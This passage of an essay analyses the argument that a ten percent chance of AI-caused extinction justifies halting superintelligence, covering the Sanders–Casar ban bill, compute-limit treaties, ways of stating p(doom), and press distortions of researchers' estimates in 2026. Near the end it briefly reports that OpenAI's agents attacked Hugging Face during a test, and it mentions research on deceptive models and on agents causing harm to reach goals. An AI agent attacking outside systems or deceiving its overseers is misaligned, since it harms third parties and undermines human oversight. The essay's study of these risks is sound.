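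The ban has no stopping point. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, Landes notes that Congress would have to pass another law to reverse it. The moderate-probability argument can't justify an open-ended ban by itself, because its objection to building AI weakens as the risk falls. Sanders and Casar would have to show that the risk can never fall far enough, or rely on another reason. Sanders gives one in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, where he says that a handful of technology oligarchs should not decide humanity's future. But that is an objection to who controls the technology, and it might not apply to a safe system under public control.

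Their definition also covers more than the word "superintelligence" suggests. It includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. A regulator could read this as including AI that is only as capable as a person. The definition separately covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is much closer to the danger in the argument.

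Sanders compares the situation to a car racing toward a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes" (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). That driver knows the cliff is there. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a cliff in the fog also has good reason to stop, but would want to check the road and drive on if it was clear. Some of the bill's supporters do think disaster is likely. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who calls an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, a far stronger claim than a ten percent chance.

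The bill was still in committee in November. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto the bill.

### Rivals who continue

A halt does little good if someone else builds the same system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement limited to the United States and China would last longer, but the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

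A lone halt could even increase the danger. Suppose the risk is 10 percent if a careful country builds superintelligence first and 15 percent if a less careful rival does. If the careful country stops, let q be the chance that the rival stops too. Leaving aside the other dangers of a halt, stopping reduces the risk only if:

(1 − q) × 15% < 10%, so q > 1/3

The careful country should therefore stop only if it expects at least a one-in-three chance that its example, a treaty or outside pressure will get the rival to stop too. If the rival is equally careful, any chance is enough to reduce the risk, although the country might still give up its lead for a very small reduction. This is why almost every serious proposal combines restraint at home with pressure abroad. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic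 co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

Those two aims may conflict. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system." Trump also refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." The two governments did agree to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline doesn't limit what either side builds.

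Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would deal with rivals by controlling computing power. It would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Inspectors would track AI chips and make sure any large collection of them stays in monitored facilities. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations that Landes gives as the trigger for Sanders's pause. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, would already have exceeded the treaty's limit.

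Limits on computing power become weaker as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. After five years, a permitted training run could achieve as much as one 243 times larger can today:

3⁵ = 243

For this reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They expect the restrictions to affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people, but governments would have to monitor those people through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. This would greatly reduce their freedom for as long as the halt lasted. Even then a secret project might escape notice, and Scher and colleagues accept that leaders could one day have to either live with the risk that someone else is building superintelligence or take the risk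 of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

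## Does the argument work as a middle path between slogans and estimates?

Scher and colleagues argue for their treaty by calling a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded their institute, is better known for a much stronger claim. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made it the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Governments that don't believe the book's claim might still accept the treaty's premise, which is one advantage of starting from 10 percent.

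Most public warnings about superintelligence either predict that everyone will die, estimate a probability and give reasons for it, or say that even a ten percent chance of catastrophe is too high. Each commits the speaker to something different.

| Statement | What the speaker must defend | What would refute it | Who can endorse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | Building superintelligence with present methods almost always ends in extinction | A convincing method of control, or good reasons to expect survival without one | People who are nearly certain |
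| "The risk is 10 percent, for these reasons" | The number and every step behind it | Evidence that one of the steps is much more or less likely | People whose own estimates are close |
| "Ten percent is too much" | The risk is at least about ten percent, and nobody should accept that much | Evidence that the risk is far lower, or that holding back is worse | People whose estimate is above the most they would accept |

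The slogan "everyone dies" is the easiest claim to understand and to attack. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) argues that an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could fight back with other AI systems. Someone who thought Franzen had only a one-in-five chance of being right could no longer say that everyone dies, but might still put the risk at 80 percent.

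An estimate with reasons shows where people disagree. Suppose someone sees an 80 percent chance that companies build superintelligence this century, a 50 percent chance that they then fail to align it, and a 25 percent chance that such a failure is catastrophic:

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 10%

A critic who accepts the first two numbers but puts the third at 5 percent gets a total of 2 percent, and both sides can see that they disagree about the third number. Good estimates also specify the outcome and the time span. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same period. But few listeners will remember all that, and they may need to accept several uncertain numbers before they reach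 the conclusion.

"Ten percent is too much" requires only a rough lower bound on the risk and a limit on how much risk is acceptable. The speaker doesn't have to say whether the risk is 10 percent or 60.

### Agreement without a shared number

People who disagree widely about the size of the risk from AI can still endorse a common position, as they did in the one-sentence statement of 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects estimates from people who signed the statement. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind had said in 2011, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Yoshua Bengio's figure was around 20 percent, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave more than 80. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave 70 percent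 and thought that people below about 20 were "being very unreasonable."

It helped that the sentence didn't ask for any particular policy. Agreement on a halt is harder, because each person compares an estimate with the largest risk they would accept:

| Estimate of the risk | Accepts at most 1% | Accepts at most 10% | Accepts at most 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | Go ahead | Go ahead |
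| 20% | Hold back | Hold back | Go ahead |
| 50% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

The last column shows the break-even risk in Bostrom's simplest model when superintelligence extends average remaining life from 40 years to 60. People who put the risk of catastrophe at 5, 20 and 50 percent can agree to hold back without settling whose estimate is right, but only if the person at 5 percent considers even that risk too high.

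They would also disagree about how much to give up to reduce the risk. Halving it saves about 205 million expected lives on the lowest of the three estimates, 820 million on the middle one and 2.05 billion on the highest. A coalition of all three can agree only on measures that its least worried member considers worthwhile, so it could agree on research and audits much more easily than on a ban.

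*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a related argument with a lower threshold, a 1 percent chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology "we can't be confident humanity would survive." This is a weaker claim than a 1 percent chance of extinction, since humanity might survive a technology that nobody had good reason to trust. But the essay concludes only that the risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures, so its supporters would need to show more to justify a halt.

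### Why Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to be blunt

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the moderate-probability argument at half the usual figure. They write on the If Anyone Builds It website that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the entire field of AI, but they think the actual risk is much higher and prefer to say so. They deny Hinton's claim that Yudkowsky is 99.999 percent sure, calling that "an insane degree of confidence."

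One of their complaints is that a single p(doom) is "defeatist" because it leaves out what people might do about the danger. Suppose two people both say 50 percent. One thinks that the risk is 50 percent whatever governments do. The other thinks that it is 5 percent with a treaty and 95 percent without one, and that a treaty is as likely as not:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 95% = 50%

One of them thinks the treaty would be useless, while the other thinks it would lower the risk by 90 percentage points. If most people with high estimates think like the second person but the public assumes they think like the first, everyone may give up on preventing a disaster they could have prevented. This is a good objection to stating any probability without conditions, including ten percent. The book's title avoids the problem by using the word "if." The airplane question also avoids it, because the passenger can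 still decide not to board.

Yudkowsky and Soares also dislike the way people in Silicon Valley trade these numbers "a bit like baseball cards," as though the numbers described a story rather than the listeners' own deaths. The press sometimes treats the numbers this way too. Below its headline, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* noted that the odds were slightly lower than the New York Jets' odds of reaching the football playoffs.

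Soares gives another reason in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He has found that when a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone, listeners treat the belief as shameful too. They are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious, serious threat. He wants people to say what they actually believe, loudly and often.

That advice is hardest on people who think disaster is likely but say only that ten percent is too much. Their statement is true, but it can mislead listeners about the size of the danger. Halving the risk sounds worthwhile to someone who thinks it will fall from 10 percent to 5, but it would be badly inadequate if the risk fell from 90 percent to 45. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent. His usual figure in 2026 was 10 to 20 percent, and a listener who hears only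 that figure can't tell that he ever put the risk above 50.

For someone who really does put the risk at ten percent, though, Soares's advice is a reason to say "ten percent," not "everyone dies."

### "A hunch with a percent sign"

Skeptics have the opposite complaint, that anyone who says ten percent is claiming too much. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign." She argues that when a well-known expert gives such a figure, it rests on the expert's reputation rather than on data, so the public has to trust the source instead of the method.

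Hinton largely agrees about the method. He told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess." A month later, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate but that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 percent. These remarks seem to conflict, since someone who can't estimate a risk can't rule out 1 percent either. Hinton can reasonably say that nobody knows enough to be 99 percent sure of survival, but that doesn't show that the risk is ten percent.

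Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* distinguishes two meanings of probability that help explain the dispute. A subjective probability expresses how confident someone is, and an objective one describes what happens when people test a claim. Hinton's ten percent is subjective, but many people take it as objective because most of the percentages they see about airplanes and medicines come from records.

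Hinton later gave a simpler defense. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him as saying that nobody would get on a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing, and that "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk." This is a modest use of the number, and it avoids most of Shendruk's criticism as long as the speaker admits that the figure is a judgment. But a government can't use a number that only means "serious" to decide whether to spend 1 percent of its budget on safety or 10, or how long to halt development.

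Shendruk also thinks talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. She cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including a self-driving car that struck a child and a scam that used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Even if she is right, the extinction risk could still be ten percent. But her point is a reason to favor measures that address both kinds of harm, such as independent testing, over measures that address only superintelligence.

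### September 2026

The argument reached its largest audience after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade," but he didn't give a probability.

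The next day Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade." He also admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up he explained that present chatbots posed little risk of extinction and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that at Anthropic "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," as International Business Times reports.

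That evening the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton about the figure. He said ten percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate." She asked whether he meant the chance that AI could kill all humans. He said yes, and she replied, "Wow... oh my God." Hinton had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, and later in 10 to 20. He now thought it might come within ten years.

By the end of the week Coxon's post had over 110 million views, according to Axios. Franzen cites a poll of about 2,300 people, dated 9 September, in which 64 percent thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. A Bloomberg journalist described the results as a year's worth of changing attitudes in one week. The poll is weak evidence that Coxon and Hubinger changed people's minds, because it is dated only one day after the resignation and critics had already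 accused the polling firm of asking leading questions about AI.

Many people treated Hubinger's post as either a disastrous gaffe or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. According to NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, the investor Michael Burry suggested that AI leaders in general were either using talk of danger to hide a slowdown in progress or advertising the power of their products before going public.

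It is harder to see what Anthropic gained from Hubinger admitting that it had no plan to control its product than what a company might gain from seeming to have a powerful one. The marketing theory also can't easily explain Coxon, who had just left, or Hinton, who quit Google in 2023 to speak freely. Carissa Véliz's view is more plausible. She told The Irish Times that for some people such forecasts might be a marketing strategy "at least in part," which means they may also believe what they say.

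### How "the next decade" became 2030

Many retellings of Hubinger's statement were close to the original but wrong about something important, as the op-ed's account of its survey had been three years earlier. People combined Coxon's claim, which had a date but no probability, with Hubinger's, which had a probability and a later date. The Irish Times gave a more than 10 per cent chance that all humans would be dead by the next World Cup, in 2030, and credited the forecast to a "whistleblower." Shendruk also changed Hubinger's decade to 2030. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), kept the ten years but attributed the estimate to Coxon.

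The likely source of the confusion is the phrase "the end of the decade," which a headline in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, a Croatian report on Coxon, shortened to "by 2030." If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026, the part that falls before the 2030 World Cup would be:

1 − 0.90^(3.8/10) ≈ 3.9%

The retelling therefore more than doubles the near-term danger. Hubinger might put that danger lower still, since he was worried about systems that don't exist yet.

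News reports changed other details of the estimates too. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, turned "more than 10%" into 10 percent and added the condition "without proper safeguards," which was not in Hubinger's original sentence. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* was more careful, noting that the figure was his personal view, not Anthropic's. Accounts differed even more on what Hinton's 10 to 20 percent referred to. Axios reported it as a chance of human extinction, Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, as a chance of societal collapse, and NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* as a chance of catastrophic harm.

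News articles had quoted Hinton incompletely before. In March 2023 an interviewer asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, and articles reported that he found it "not inconceivable." *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* includes the beginning of his answer, which those articles left out. He laughed and said the chance was between "naught percent and 100 percent."

A 4 percent risk by 2030 would still alarm most people, so the mistake about the date doesn't defeat the argument, but it does make the argument easier to dismiss later. If nothing terrible has happened by 2030, people who remember the wrong date may conclude that Hubinger was mistaken, although his estimate runs to 2036. Survival until then wouldn't refute him either, because an estimate only a little above 10 percent implies that humanity will probably survive.

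The confusion also made opponents seem further apart than they were. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at zero. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2030s could nearly agree with him and still accept Hubinger's estimate. Huang told Ezra Klein that the ten percent figure was "not grounded on science" and that there had been enough predictions. But his own figure of zero is also a prediction, with no better data behind it.

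### Why do they keep building?

Coxon anticipated the question most readers asked, which was why AI researchers were still building the technology if they really believed it was so dangerous. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly," so they felt obliged to build it themselves.

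Anthropic's safety work gives this answer some support. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes the company's automated tools for finding deception in models and its experiments on whether AI agents will cause harm to reach a goal. A less careful company might not do this work or publish its embarrassing results. If superintelligence is coming anyway, who builds it could matter a great deal.

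But a careful company that joins a race also makes the race faster. Suppose the risk is 15 percent if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 10 percent if a careful one does. Let c be the chance that the careful company wins, and s the extra risk, in percentage points, that its participation creates by hurrying everyone. Joining lowers the total risk only if:

s < c × (15 − 10)

With a one-in-three chance of winning, the company does more harm than good if it adds more than about 1.7 percentage points to the danger. The people best placed to estimate the added danger are company employees, whose careers and money depend on a low estimate.

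When Hinton left Google in 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself for his life's work with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. By late 2026 he was much harsher about others. Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) reports his view that Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk fully understand the risks but care only about money. He can't know that, but if he is right, it is also a reason for a more careful company to stay in the race.

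Coxon's objection is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he called joining the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from inside a private company. He argued that anyone who tries to hurry alignment should first be extraordinarily confident that no safer path exists. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he considered Anthropic's efforts sincere but thought no company could responsibly build AI that exceeds human ability without government action or a coordinated slowdown.

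If each company builds only because the others do, all of them should welcome a binding agreement to slow down. Senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta signed the July letter about pacing AI research, and Amodei and Altman backed a slower pace in September. But Hinton complains that companies say they want regulation and then reject nearly every specific proposal.

Huang drew a different conclusion. Dina reports in *'Don't ship the product'* (2026) that he told companies not to release models they can't control, and that he supported outside auditors. In *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese account of the interview, 董 reports that Huang said a company whose technology is truly unsafe should stop releasing it or close the laboratory. Huang couldn't understand why companies wanted exemptions from antitrust and liability law before they would control their own pace.

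Huang therefore accepts a version of the argument's conclusion but rejects its ten percent figure. But his rule is too narrow, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models involved had not been released. Hinton also points out that Huang sells chips and has a large financial interest in preventing a slowdown.

### What sincerity is evidence of

Developers who keep building may still believe what they say about the danger. Some may think a careful company lowers the risk, and others may want the money, or value the possible cures enough to accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Fortune (2023) reports that Hinton considered the risk existential but called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and wanted companies to continue development while spending comparable resources on safety. Three years later he wanted development to slow down.

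The airplane question relies on testimony, so a passenger has no reason to listen to the engineers' warning if they don't believe it themselves. But sincere engineers can be mistaken, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to choose a career in alignment. Marks's remark about senior employees has the same weakness, since they may know more or may have joined earlier because they were more worried.

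Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is serious. Suppose also that an alignment researcher would sincerely warn about it 90 percent of the time if it were serious, and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. After hearing one such warning, the listener should raise the 20 percent to:

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 27%

The numbers are invented, but they show why a sincere warning can deserve attention while leaving much uncertain. A second warning from someone with the same training, friends and employer would add less. The listener would learn more from the researcher's reasons, or from a warning by someone who had expected to find no danger.
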